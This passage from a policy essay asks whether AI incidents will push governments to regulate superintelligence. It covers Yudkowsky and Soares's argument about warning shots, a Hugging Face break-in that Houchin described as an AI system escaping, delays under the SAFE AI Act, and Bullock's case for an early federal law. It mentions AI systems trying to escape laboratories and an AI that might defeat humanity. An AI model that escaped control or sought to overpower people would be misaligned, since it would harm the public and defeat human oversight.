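Others expect governments to respond badly or not at all. The fullest version of this argument is *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will involve a weaker system. Companies could then blame the people who misused it, or say that a smarter model would have refused to help. They also argue that smaller warnings lose their force through repetition, since an AI's first attempt to escape in a laboratory makes news but later, better attempts seem familiar.

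Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance of this should have been enough reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research continued largely unchecked around the world, although they acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. As a counterexample, they point out that after September 11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one.

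The break-in at Hugging Face is partial evidence against them. The model was not superintelligent, but Houchin described the event as an AI system escaping, and lawmakers in both parties proposed bills aimed at the models themselves. A government can also misread a shock and still pass a law, as the creation of the nuclear security agency showed, but the law may address the wrong problem. A law on stolen models or misuse by criminals could satisfy the forecast question while doing nothing about systems that act on their own.

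A further objection is that an ordinary delay is too long for AI. If a law passes on day 312 and most of its duties start 18 months later, those duties will start about 28 months after the break-in. GPT-4 was a year old in March 2024, 28 months before the break-in. A law written for the chatbots of that time would have missed much of what teams of agents did in July 2026, just as the EU's 2021 proposal had no category that suited ChatGPT. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem for this reason.

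Governments can respond faster by acting under existing authority, as they did with Fable 5, or by giving officials emergency powers that take effect immediately. Congress can also let an agency update its rules, so the law need not name today's technology. Bullock favours this approach but warns that the government cannot build the necessary expertise in days or even months. He describes the Fable decision as a scramble by officials who were caught by surprise and relied on legal powers not designed for AI. He therefore wants Congress to pass a modest federal law early, even if the Commerce Department runs it poorly at first, so that the powers and some trained staff are in place when political support for stronger action arrives.
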